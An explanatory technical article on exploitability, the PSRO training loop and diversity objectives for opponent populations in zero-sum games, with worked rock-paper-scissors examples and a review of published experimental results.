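# Diversity objectives and quality-diversity search in training against opponent populations

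## What is an exploit, and why can self-play miss it?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. If the task is a game, the agent also needs opponents. Developers usually use copies of the agent, its earlier versions, or separately trained programs, and these make up its opponent population. Diversity objectives and quality-diversity search are two ways of making that population more varied. A diversity objective gives a new opponent extra reward for differing from the existing ones. Quality-diversity search, which grew out of evolutionary computation, looks for many solutions that differ from one another and that each perform well for their type. Researchers hope that an agent trained against more kinds of opponent will have fewer weaknesses that a new opponent could exploit.

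### Policies, best responses and exploitability

The games here have two players and are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A state is the game's situation at a given moment, such as a position on a Go board or the postures of two wrestling robots. A policy is a rule that gives an agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. A player can also use a mixture, drawing one of several policies at random with fixed probabilities and playing it for the whole game.

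Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work through by hand. It has a single state and three basic policies, and the row player's payoffs are:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A best response is a policy that scores as well as possible against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to rock is paper. When each player's policy is a best response to the other's, neither can gain by changing alone, and the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy is guaranteed to earn, on average, at least a fixed amount called the value of the game against any opponent.

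Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies falls short of equilibrium. The definition in Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, is, for two players,

$$\epsilon(\sigma)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\max_{\pi_i}\left[u_i(\pi_i,\sigma_{-i})-u_i(\sigma)\right]$$

Here σ is the pair of policies or mixtures, σ₋ᵢ is the opponent's policy or mixture, and uᵢ is player i's expected payoff. The maximum is over every policy in the game, including ones nobody has trained yet. The formula therefore gives how much each player could gain by switching to a best response, averaged over the two players.

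If both players always play rock, each could gain 1 by switching to paper, so the exploitability is 1. Now suppose the players can mix only rock and paper, while a challenger can use any move. If they play rock with probability p, a challenger earns p by playing paper and (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p by playing scissors. The larger of these payoffs is smallest when the two are equal, at p = 1/3. The best mixture is therefore one third rock and two thirds paper, with an exploitability of 1/3. Against an even mixture of all three moves, every reply earns 0, so the exploitability is 0.

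*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also averages the two players' gains, but the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses their sum, which would make the figures above 2, 2/3 and 0.

In a large game, nobody can compute the most an opponent could win against an agent. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, describe the calculation as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, with roughly 10¹⁴ decision points, and hopeless for Go, with about 10¹⁷⁰. They instead freeze the agent and train an attacker, a policy meant only to beat that agent. The attacker's winnings give a lower bound, since a better attacker might win more. They also note that a strong chess program that loses to one ingenious line of play is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns,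 because a best response beats both every time. It therefore helps to know how much training an attacker needed, as well as how often it wins.

An exploit, then, is a way of playing that beats an agent by leading it into states it handles badly.

### Self-play and cycles

In self-play, an agent trains against itself. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) describes this as a loop that finds a policy that does better against the current one, makes it the current one, and repeats. The loop produces progress only if a policy that beats the current version also beats all earlier versions. This is true in a transitive game, where every policy has a rating and the difference in ratings determines the result, so each round of self-play raises the agent's rating. Chess and Go programs have improved a lot this way.

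The moves in rock-paper-scissors can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. A self-play agent that starts with rock learns paper, then scissors to beat paper, then rock to beat scissors. Each new move beats the previous one, but after three steps the agent is back at rock and its exploitability is still 1. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game cyclic if every policy's wins and losses cancel out over the whole range of opponents. They prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Few games are purely one or the other, so a self-play agent can improve and cycle at the same time.

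This argument applies only to naive self-play. Keeping a population is a reasonable way to address cycling, but evidently not the only one. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024), in *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, prove that one self-play method approaches an equilibrium of a regularised game, which has a smoothing term added to the payoffs. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, compared algorithms over 7,000 training runs on five games that are large by research standards but small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Methods descended from fictitious play and double oracle, the two classical ways of responding to a collection of past policies, did not outperform generic policy-gradient methods.

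### The PSRO loop

The best-known way of building such a population is policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017). It extends the double oracle algorithm of 2003 by letting reinforcement learning find the best responses approximately. The loop has four steps:

1. Fill the payoff table. Play the policies in the population against one another many times and record the average results. The table defines the restricted game, in which each player may only choose among the policies already in the population.
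2. Solve the restricted game for a mixture, most often its Nash equilibrium.
3. Train a best response to that mixture. In each episode the new policy faces an opponent drawn from the mixture. Since the opponents no longer change, this is an ordinary single-agent learning problem.
4. Add the new policy to the population and return to step 1.

Step 1 discards much of the information about how the players played. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) explains that the restricted game treats each full policy as a single move and keeps only its expected return. A contest with thousands of decisions becomes one cell in a table, with no record of the states the players passed through.

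In rock-paper-scissors, the loop can start from rock alone. (Lanctot and colleagues start from uniformly random play, which is already the equilibrium in this game.) The table has one entry, the mixture is all rock, and the best response is paper. Paper beats rock, so once paper joins the population, the restricted game's equilibrium is all paper. The best response to that is scissors. Once scissors joins, the equilibrium is an even mixture of all three, no response gains anything against it, and the loop can stop.

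In the middle round, the population allowed a mixture with an exploitability of only 1/3, but the solver chose pure paper, with an exploitability of 1, because a table of only rock and paper gives no reason to guard against scissors. Because of this gap, later work also tracks population exploitability, which is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture a population allows. The same table also makes rock look worthless, since rock never beats anything in it. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that, in general, a policy that seems dominated may still belong to a cycle whose other members have not been found yet.

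In a finite game with exact best responses, PSRO with a Nash solver reaches an equilibrium, but it may have to add every policy in the game first, as in the example above. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for any solver that picks the mixture from the restricted game's payoffs alone. For any such solver and any number N, there is a symmetric game with N basic policies in which the loop either never reaches equilibrium or reaches it only after adding all N. These are worst-case games, and ordinary games may require fewer policies. But Go has far too many policies to add them all, so in practice training stops with nearly all possible opponents outside the population.

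### Beating the whole population and losing to an outsider

Beating or tying everything in its population is good evidence that the final agent will hold up against a newcomer who plays much like the members, but it may be very little evidence about one who plays differently. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy using the states that come up in play, and those states depend on both players. If no opponent ever steers the game into some region, the agent gets no reward signal there. Its neural network will still output an action if the game reaches that region, but the action is a by-product of training on other states. Lanctot and colleagues saw this limitation in double oracle, where responses to equilibrium strategies cannot generalise to parts of a zero-sum game that no equilibrium strategy reaches.

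Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, prove a related result for a learner with a fixed set of recorded games. In their example, each player has two actions, and the data include unlimited samples of three of the four combinations but none of the fourth, whose payoff is 0 in one version of the game and 1 in another. That payoff determines which pair of actions is the equilibrium, and the data include the equilibrium pair of both versions. No algorithm can tell the versions apart from these data, so for any strategies it outputs, there is a version in which the two players' possible gains from switching add up to at least 0.25. In general, the data must include each side's equilibrium strategy played against every strategy the other side might try.

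The theorem doesn't apply directly to PSRO, which collects fresh data every round. Its data requirement is also a worst case, and *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) shows that some games need less. But the kind of data that was missing is still relevant to PSRO. The learner had data on good play by both sides, but it also needed data on what happens when one side departs from good play, as an attacker can.

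Strong opponents don't necessarily provide those departures. Timbers and colleagues matched a poorly trained agent against a near-perfect equilibrium player at Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker. The equilibrium player won, but only about 30% as much as a best response could have. Equilibrium play guards against exploitation but doesn't target the opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, choosing each move with equal probability only ties on average against an opponent who always plays rock.

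A population of varied opponents does better at this, though not perfectly. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) used 43 hand-written programs that play 1,000-round matches and try to predict each other's moves. Most were entries to old programming competitions. For each program, they found the member of the population that beat it most heavily, by 316 points on average. They then trained eight learning agents against each program and kept the best result, which averaged 420. So even with dozens of independently written programs to choose from, the most damaging opponent in the population understated how heavily an outsider could beat a program.

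### The simulated-robot attackers

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration that this matters for trained neural networks. The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained in pairs, each against random old versions of its opponent, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the victims and trained attackers against them for 20 million steps. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. An attacker playing the blocker stopped the runner in 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The attacker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

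To test whether the attacker's posture made the runner lose, the researchers hid the opponent's position from the runner. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%, but it beat the attacker 99% of the time.

Gleave and colleagues also tested whether any strange opponent would win, using one blocker that moved at random and another that lay limp. Each won less than 1% of games against the runner, and they did no better in a sumo-wrestling game, though they won 30% to 50% of games in a penalty shoot-out. The random opponent produced activity in the victim's network almost as unlike that of normal play as the attacker did. So unfamiliar states are not in themselves exploits, and most of these victims coped with them unless the opponent had been optimised to beat them.

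Retraining the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new attacker, trained against the retrained runner, then won at least as often as the first one had before the retraining, but it had to trip the runner instead of confusing it. Later attackers have beaten far stronger agents, including Go programs, using the same basic method of freezing the victim and training against it.

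### Three meanings of coverage

The runner's training could be said to have lacked coverage, but "coverage" has at least three meanings in this literature, and improving it in one sense may not improve it in another.

State coverage is the share of relevant states that training visits. For an agent's safety, the relevant states are those that some opponent could bring about against it. These are only some of the game's states, but usually far more than its training partners produce. The runner had trouble because it had met upright blockers in training but never one lying on the floor in that position.

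Strategy coverage is the share of the distinct ways of playing that a population contains. Czempin and Gleave (2022) refer to this idea in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* when they hope that several opponents will increase "the coverage of the space of opponent policies". They observe that the number of high-level strategies is only loosely related to the size of the state space. Some simple matrix games are strategically complex, while some video games with very large state spaces allow only a few sensible plans. A population could contain every sensible plan in such a game and still never visit most of its states, including those that only a senseless-looking plan would reach.

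Quality-diversity algorithms use feature coverage, the share of measured behaviours that a search has filled in. The designer picks a few measurements, called behaviour descriptors, and the algorithm looks for good solutions with many different values of them. Yao and colleagues remark that researchers often hand-craft such measures for each task. If the descriptors for a blocker were its average height and speed, a search might fill every combination and still count all motionless bodies on the ground as one behaviour, even though the limp one hardly ever beat the runner and the contorted one nearly always did.

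Diversity objectives reward differences in strategies or features, because designers can compare and score those. Opponents that play differently should lead the game into different states, so training should cover more states as a side effect. But the added states may not include those the agent handles badly. An opponent can earn the diversity bonus by losing in a new way, or by varying something the designer happened to measure, without ever bringing about such a state.

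## What do diversity terms in PSRO reward?

Diversity terms act in step 3 of the PSRO loop, where they add a bonus to the payoff that the new policy maximises:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\Big[\sum_j \sigma_j\,u(\pi,\pi_j)+\lambda\,\mathrm{Div}(\pi,\mathfrak{P})\Big]$$

Here σⱼ is the probability of opponent πⱼ in the mixture, u is the expected payoff, 𝔓 is the population, and λ is the weight on diversity. Setting λ to 0 gives an ordinary best response. The methods differ mainly in how they define Div. Some compare policies' results against a set of opponents, and others compare the actions policies take and the states they reach.

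### Effective diversity and the rectified response

Balduzzi and colleagues start from the payoff table A, in which each policy's row lists its results against every member of the population. Mixing policies averages their rows, and the gamescape is the set of all rows that such mixtures can produce. For rock, paper and scissors, the gamescape is a triangle with one move at each corner, and adding a second copy of scissors does not change the triangle.

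They wanted populations with large gamescapes both for safety and to win more from weak opponents than equilibrium play does. Suppose a population contains unreliable versions of rock, paper and scissors, which beat one another only slightly more often than not. Playing each equally often is already an equilibrium, so ordinary PSRO finds nothing to add. But a more reliable version of paper would win more from an opponent who always plays rock.

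Their measure, effective diversity, is

$$d(\mathfrak{P})=\sum_{i,j} p_i\,p_j\,\max(A_{ij},0)$$

where p is the equilibrium mixture of the restricted game. Only wins count, and only those between policies that have some weight in the equilibrium. Rock, paper and scissors have three winning pairings, each with weight 1/9, so their score is 1/3. Rock and paper alone score 0, because the equilibrium is all paper. This exclusion of losers is intentional. The authors write that they are not interested "in agents that lose in new and surprising ways".

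The training rule that goes with this measure is the rectified Nash response. Each policy with weight in the equilibrium gets a successor, which trains only against the equilibrium opponents that the original policy beats or ties. Rock's successor faces rock and scissors but never paper. Balduzzi and colleagues give a geometric reason for ignoring weaknesses. Training rock against paper would make it more like scissors, and the same goes for the other two, so the three policies would move towards one another and the gamescape would shrink.

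They tested the rule on Colonel Blotto, in which two players each spread 10 coins over three areas and the higher bid wins each area, and on differentiable Lotto, a smooth variant. With the same number of calls to the training routine, the rectified response produced stronger populations than self-play or ordinary PSRO across a wide range of budgets. In Lotto, it was the only method whose gamescape grew at every iteration. They compared the methods by playing their populations against one another, so the results show which population was stronger but not how either would fare against a newly trained attacker.

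The rectified response can also miss a policy that ordinary PSRO would find. Suppose rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move, X, that beats each of the other three by 2/5. X is then the equilibrium, since nothing beats it. Starting from rock, the rectified response adds paper and then scissors, because each wins by 1 where X would win by only 2/5. The equilibrium of these three is an even mixture, and the ordinary best response to it is X, which earns 2/5 while the others earn 0. But under the rectified response, rock's successor trains only against rock and scissors, the moves rock ties or beats. Rock averages 1/2 against them, which is more than X earns. The same goes for paper and scissors, so every successor is a copy of its original and the loop stops without finding X.

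McAleer, Lanier and colleagues proved in *Pipeline PSRO* (2020) that the rectified response doesn't always converge to an equilibrium, even with exact best responses. Their counterexample starts from rock. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues had already reported in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) that the method failed in two small poker games. It settled early on highly exploitable mixtures and, to their surprise, did not make the populations' behaviour more diverse overall. They point out that Balduzzi and colleagues developed the method for symmetric games, and these poker games are not symmetric.

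Balduzzi and colleagues themselves describe another possible failure. If every agent has its own weakness, the method can keep finding exploits that each work on only one agent. The gamescape grows each time, but the population becomes a large collection of narrow specialists.

### Expected cardinality

In *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021) objected to ignoring weak policies, which may handle niche tasks or lead to stronger policies later. Their measure therefore counts every policy in the population, including those with no weight in the equilibrium. It uses a determinantal point process, a probability model that here draws a random subset of the population and is unlikely to pick policies with similar payoff rows together. The diversity score is the subset's average size, called its expected cardinality.

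To calculate it, multiply the payoff table by its own transpose to get L = AAᵀ. Each entry of L is the inner product of two payoff rows, which is large when the rows are long and point the same way. The probability of a subset is proportional to the determinant of its part of L. Geometrically, this is the squared volume of a box whose edges are the subset's payoff rows, and similar rows make a flat box with little volume. The average size then has a simple formula:

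$$\mathrm{EC}(\mathfrak{P})=\mathrm{Tr}\big(I-(L+I)^{-1}\big)=\sum_i\frac{\mu_i}{1+\mu_i}$$

The μᵢ are the eigenvalues of L, which measure how far the payoff rows extend in independent directions. Each contributes less than 1 to the sum, so extending the rows further in a direction where they already extend far adds little, while extending them in a new direction can add much more.

Three small populations show how this works:

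- Two copies of rock always tie, so A and L contain only zeros. Both eigenvalues are 0 and the score is 0.
- For rock and paper, A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and L is the identity matrix. Both eigenvalues are 1, so the score is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. In terms of subsets, the model is equally likely to draw nothing, rock, paper or both, and the average size is 1.
- For rock, paper and scissors, L has 2 in each diagonal entry and −1 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are 3, 3 and 0, so the score is 3/4 + 3/4 + 0 = 1.5. The zero appears because the three payoff rows add up to nothing. They lie in a plane, the box they form is flat, and the model never draws all three together.

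Counting independent rows (the rank of the table) would be simpler, but it counts tiny differences as much as large ones. Perez Nieves and colleagues give the example of a policy that plays rock 99% of the time and another that plays it 98%. Adding the second policy to a population that contains the first can raise the rank by 1, but it barely changes the expected cardinality.

In the game with X, adding X to rock, paper and scissors raises the score from 1.5 to 2.149. Adding a second copy of any of the three raises it only to 1.667, so the diversity term favours X. This improves on the rectified response but not on ordinary PSRO, which, according to the paper, would also find X. An exact copy ought to add no diversity, but it raises the score because it also enters the table as an additional opponent, which makes the other rows longer.

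Perez Nieves and colleagues also offer a proof that each policy added under their objective strictly enlarges the gamescape, but there must be exceptions. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, once the population has all three moves, every other policy is a mixture of them, so adding one can't enlarge the gamescape. Yao and colleagues later proved that enlarging the gamescape does not necessarily make the population less exploitable.

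### Earning the bonus by losing

Expected cardinality does not distinguish winning from losing. Replacing X with a policy that loses to rock, paper and scissors by 2/5 each leaves the matrix L unchanged, so the score is still 2.149. More generally, in a symmetric zero-sum game, reversing the sign of all a new policy's results does not change the expected cardinality, so a policy that loses to the population would earn the same bonus as one that beats it by the same margins.

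The largest bonus can go to a policy that loses to every other policy. Suppose a player may also resign at the start, losing by 1 to any of the three moves. Adding this policy to the population gives L four eigenvalues of 3 and doubles the score from 1.5 to 3, the highest score that four policies can reach in a symmetric zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1.

The payoff term penalizes the resigning policy, but whether the penalty outweighs the diversity bonus depends on λ. Against the even mixture of rock, paper and scissors, a copy of rock earns 0 and the resigning policy earns −1. The resigning policy's diversity score is higher by 1.333, so its total score is higher whenever λ is above 0.75. The risk of selecting such a policy is greatest when the population is already close to equilibrium within the restricted game and no known policy can gain much against the mixture. The better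 candidates then have nearly equal payoffs, so the diversity term determines the choice.

Perez Nieves and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They built a random game of 150 strategies, 25 of them particularly bad, and tried replacing expected cardinality with the overall size of the payoffs. That version kept selecting bad strategies. They argue that expected cardinality would select at most one, because the others would then no longer be diverse. Their argument works for identical losing policies, since a second resigning policy would raise the score only from 3 to 3.21. But in a large game, policies can lose heavily to some opponents and narrowly to others in many combinations, each with a different payoff row.

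They are also right that weak policies can sometimes be useful, as part of a cycle not yet found or as a starting point for further training. But the payoff table doesn't show which weak policies are useful in these ways. A weak policy may also have little effect on training unless it improves. If it loses to every other member of the population, it gets no weight in the equilibrium of the restricted game, so later best responses never play against it. Even if it leads the game into unusual states, the other policies don't learn to handle them.

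Effective diversity avoids rewarding such losers, but like expected cardinality, it depends only on policies' results against opponents already in the population. Suppose two blockers each stop the runner half the time, one by standing in its way and one by lying on the ground. If they also have the same results against every other opponent, their payoff rows are identical and the second counts as a copy. The table also can't show how a policy would do against opponents not yet found. Balduzzi and colleagues compare this gap to the exploration problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent can't know the value of what it hasn't tried.

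### Distance from the gamescape

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games*, measure how far a new policy's payoff row lies outside the existing gamescape:

$$\mathrm{Div}_{\text{rew}}(\pi)=\min_{\beta\ge 0,\ \sum_k\beta_k=1}\big\lVert A^{\top}\beta-a_{\pi}\big\rVert^2$$

Here a_π is the new policy's row of results, and β gives the weights of a mixture of existing policies. The score is the squared distance between the new policy's results and those of the mixture that comes closest to matching them. If some mixture already produces the same results, the score is 0.

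With rock and paper as both the population and the opponents, the gamescape is the line segment between (0, −1) and (1, 0). Scissors has the row (−1, 1), and its squared distance from the segment is 4.5. For a policy that plays rock and paper equally often, the squared distance is 0. It is 1 both for a policy that loses to rock and paper by 1 and for a policy that beats them by 1, so this measure can also reward losing.

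Finding the closest mixture is an optimisation problem in itself, with no formula for the answer. For training, Liu, Jia and colleagues therefore use a lower bound that they can differentiate:

$$F(\pi)=\frac{s_{\min}^2\,\big(1-\mathbf{1}^{\top}(A^{\top})^{\dagger}a_{\pi}\big)^2}{M}+\big\lVert\big(I-A^{\top}(A^{\top})^{\dagger}\big)a_{\pi}\big\rVert^2$$

M is the number of existing policies, s_min is the smallest singular value of A, and † marks the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that exists for any matrix. The second term measures the part of the new row that no weighted sum of existing rows can match. The first term depends on how far the weights that match the rest of the row are from adding to 1. The bound allows negative weights, which no actual mixture can have, so it can be 0 for a policy outside the gamescape.

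The gradient of F shows, for each opponent, whether a better or a worse result would move the new policy further from the gamescape. The training procedure picks an opponent according to the size of its entry in the gradient and trains the policy to do better or worse against that opponent depending on the entry's sign. It therefore sometimes explicitly trains the policy to lose. Liu, Jia and colleagues warn that from a bad starting point the diversity term would push the policy "toward worse rewards", so they train for payoff first and apply the term afterwards.

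### Differences in states and actions

Liu, Jia and colleagues combine this distance with a measure of behaviour. It uses the occupancy measure, which records how often play reaches each state and which actions the players take there:

$$\rho_{\pi}(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi)\;\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here π stands for both players' policies together, and γ is a discount factor just below 1 that gives later moments less weight. The diversity term is the mismatch between the occupancy with the new policy π′ᵢ and the occupancy with the player's current mixture σᵢ, against the same opponents σ₋ᵢ:

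$$\mathrm{Div}_{\text{occ}}(\pi'_i)=D_f\big(\rho_{\pi'_i,\sigma_{-i}}\,\big\Vert\,\rho_{\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i}}\big)$$

D_f is an f-divergence, one of a family of functions that measure how much two probability distributions differ. In a game with a single decision, it measures how much the players' action probabilities differ.

Nobody can compute occupancies exactly in a large game, so Liu, Jia and colleagues approximate the term with the prediction error of a neural network:

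1. Play games between members of the current mixtures, and record the states and actions that occur.
2. Create one network with random weights and leave it fixed. Its outputs are arbitrary.
3. Train a second network to reproduce those outputs on the recorded states and actions.
4. While training the new policy, add a bonus at each step equal to the difference between the two networks' outputs.

The second network usually predicts well on situations like those in its training data and badly elsewhere, so the bonus draws the new policy towards unfamiliar states and actions. The bonus is just extra reward, so it fits easily into ordinary reinforcement learning. It can also distinguish the standing blocker from the one on the ground, which the payoff table could not.

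However, both occupancies use the same mixture of opponents, so the term can reward only what the new policy can bring about against that mixture. A runner training against upright blockers will never meet one lying on the ground, however much it varies its own movements. A new blocker could earn the bonus by lying down, but the runner would train against it only if the blocker's results earned it some weight in the mixture.

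Comparing the new policy with the current mixture instead of the whole population can also reward a policy that the population already contains. If the population contains rock and paper, the equilibrium mixture plays only paper. A second copy of rock differs from paper as much as scissors does, so it earns the same bonus. The bonus also depends only on how unfamiliar a situation is, so an unfamiliar state that every agent handles well earns as much as one that reveals a weakness.

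### A common form

Many of these measures turn out to have a similar structure. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Diversity Measure for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe each policy by a list of features φ, compare every pair of policies with a similarity function K, and put the results in a matrix. Their measure is a sum over that matrix's eigenvalues:

$$\mathrm{UDM}(\mathfrak{P})=\sum_i f(\mu_i)$$

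The choice of features, similarity function and f determines the measure:

| Measure | Features of a policy | Similarity K | f(μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective diversity | Payoff row, weighted by the equilibrium | Inner product | μ |
| Population diversity | Action probabilities in each state | Varies | ln μ |
| Expected cardinality | Payoff row | Inner product | μ/(1 + μ) |
| The 2022 paper's own choice | Payoff row | (Inner product + 1)³ | 1/(1 + e^−μ) − 1/2 |

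Population diversity, an earlier measure from single-agent learning, is the determinant of the similarity matrix. It is 0 whenever the population contains two identical policies. With f(μ) = μ, the sum equals the total of the squared lengths of the feature rows and does not depend on how similar the rows are to one another. A function that levels off, as in the last two rows of the table, avoids both problems.

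The unification is incomplete. Matching effective diversity requires replacing a sum of absolute values with a sum of squares, and different policies may maximize the two sums. The table omits the distance from the gamescape because it scores a single new policy rather than a whole population. The common form still doesn't solve the problem of losing. The policy that beats rock, paper and scissors by 2/5 and the one that loses to them by 2/5 produce the same inner products, so the 2022 measure also gives them equal scores.

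### What the original experiments found

All three later papers used a payoff table of 888 policies from the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Perez Nieves and colleagues report that their method reached the lowest exploitability of those they compared, using fewer than 50 policies, while the others stopped improving. It came close to zero exploitability in almost all of the 28 games they tested this way. Liu, Jia and colleagues and Liu, Yu and colleagues then each reported even lower exploitability with their own diversity measures. These results made it reasonable to believe that diversity terms helped PSRO escape cycles.

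In the AlphaStar experiment, though, the table is the whole game, and no StarCraft is played. Each agent is a mixture of the table's 888 policies, so exploitability is exact but covers only opponents built from those 888. The experiment also applied the diversity term differently from the general formula. Perez Nieves and colleagues used a weight of 0.15 as a probability. At each update, the new policy moved towards the best response with probability 0.85, and otherwise towards whichever of the 888 had the highest diversity score, regardless of its payoff.

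The second standard test was the non-transitive mixture game. Each player picks a point on a plane with several humps arranged in a ring. Points near the centre of a hump earn more in general, but the humps beat one another in cycles, so a good population has to cover all of them. Perez Nieves and colleagues found that ordinary PSRO and the rectified response failed to do this, while their own method came close to zero exploitability.

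The two follow-up papers give figures for more methods. The most informative baseline is Pipeline PSRO, which has no diversity term. It trains several policies in parallel, each against the equilibrium of those below it in the pipeline. The table gives exploitability multiplied by 100. Its two columns come from versions of the game with nine and seven humps, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

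| Method | Liu, Jia and colleagues | Liu, Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO | 54.66 ± 0.06 | 33.71 ± 0.37 |
| Rectified response | 54.90 ± 0.10 | 35.11 ± 0.23 |
| Pipeline PSRO | 13.21 ± 0.29 | 2.34 ± 0.43 |
| Expected cardinality | 13.24 ± 0.33 | 2.05 ± 0.38 |
| Pipeline PSRO with gamescape distance | 13.77 ± 0.40 | |
| Pipeline PSRO with occupancy mismatch | 41.13 ± 1.06 | |
| Pipeline PSRO with both terms | 13.26 ± 0.24 | |
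| 2022 unified measure | | 2.07 ± 0.37 |

Plain Pipeline PSRO achieved nearly all of the improvement over PSRO without any diversity term. The best diversity methods did about as well, and adding the occupancy term alone tripled its exploitability. These results are hard to reconcile with what Liu, Jia and colleagues state in their abstract, that their method has the lowest exploitability in this game.

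They argue that exploitability is the wrong measure because it tests only the mixture the solver chooses. They propose population effectivity, which in a symmetric zero-sum game is population exploitability with the sign reversed. The argument is sound, but the gains on this measure were also small. Against the strongest opponents they trained, population effectivity (again multiplied by 100) was −12.18 with both terms and −12.51 with plain Pipeline PSRO. Liu, Yu and colleagues reported 1.81 and 1.12. Their estimate for plain Pipeline PSRO rose from 0.10 to 1.12 when the opponents became stronger. Stronger opponents shouldn't raise a population's effectivity, so the error in these estimates may be larger than the differences between methods.

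The most realistic test was Google Research Football, a simulated game with 11 players a side and 3,000 steps per match. Liu, Jia and colleagues found that PSRO with both diversity terms beat the game's built-in teams by more goals than any other method they tried. It won 78% of direct matches against ordinary PSRO, 74% against self-play and 57% against PSRO with the gamescape distance alone. This is better evidence of a practical benefit than the mixture game, but the result was sensitive to the diversity weight. With the gamescape distance alone, the win rate against ordinary PSRO was 61% at a weight of 0.5, but 48% at 0.2 and 49% at 1.0.

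The published version of *Towards Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* lists the extensive tuning needed to choose its diversity weights as a limitation. It says that the right weight should depend on how cyclic the game is, and that plain self-play might be enough in a game with few cycles. Diversity terms also require extra computation. Perez Nieves and colleagues estimate that in a matrix game their term multiplies the work per iteration by roughly the number of policies in the population, so comparing methods by iteration makes theirs look better than comparing them at equal computing budgets.

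Liu, Jia and colleagues did not estimate exploitability in the football game because they considered approximate best responses too inaccurate there. They instead tested the finished agents against the built-in teams and the other methods' policies, none of which had trained specifically to beat those agents.

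## Does a more diverse population come closer to equilibrium?

Training with a diversity term can raise a population's diversity score without making the population any harder to beat. To detect this, researchers need to measure how hard the population is to beat separately from its diversity. Yao and colleagues built their 2023 paper around such a measure. They proved that the older diversity terms do not reliably improve it, and proposed a new term that they argue does.

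### Population exploitability and the policy hull

The policy hull of a population is the set of all mixtures that can be formed from its members. The hull of rock and paper contains every policy that plays rock with some probability and paper the rest of the time, but nothing that ever plays scissors. Population exploitability is the exploitability of the best choice in the hull:

$$\mathrm{PE}(\mathfrak{P})=\min_{\sigma\in\mathcal{H}(\mathfrak{P})}\epsilon(\sigma)$$

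Here 𝓗(𝔓) is the policy hull and ε is exploitability. The mixture has to come from the population, but the challenger can use any policy in the game. In a symmetric zero-sum game where both players draw on the same population, the formula gives the smallest worst-case loss any such mixture can achieve. For a population of rock and paper, this loss is the 1/3 found earlier.

Population exploitability is 0 exactly when the hull contains an equilibrium. It also can't rise when a new policy joins, because all the old mixtures are still available. The exploitability of the mixture that PSRO actually chooses can rise, as McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2022) show in *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* with a game of three strategies. The second strategy beats the first by 1, and the third beats the second by 2 but ties with the first. Starting from the first strategy alone, exploitability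 is 1. Once the second joins, the restricted game's equilibrium plays only the second, and exploitability rises to 2. But the population now also allows a mixture of two thirds first and one third second, which loses at most 2/3. (The paper adds the two players' gains instead of averaging them, so its figures are twice as large.)

The idea of population exploitability predates the term. Bighashdel and colleagues point out that it is essentially the regret of the "minimum-regret constrained profile", a concept from 2010. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) had already argued for judging populations by this measure. In the paper's synthetic matrix game, the measure fell much more smoothly over training than the regret of the restricted equilibrium. The paper also acknowledged that nobody can compute the measure exactly in a large game, because that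 requires repeated searches for the best challenger.

A new policy can enlarge the policy hull without changing the gamescape, because the hull contains the policies themselves, while the gamescape contains only their payoffs against a particular set of opponents.

### Where payoff novelty goes wrong

Yao and colleagues prove that enlarging the gamescape is neither sufficient nor necessary for lowering population exploitability. The proof consists of counterexamples.

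In one of them, player 1 can play rock, paper, scissors or an improved version of each, while player 2 has only the ordinary three. Each improved move has the same results as its ordinary version, except that it beats that version instead of tying with it. Player 1's population contains scissors, improved rock and improved paper, and player 2's contains rock, paper and an even mixture of the two.

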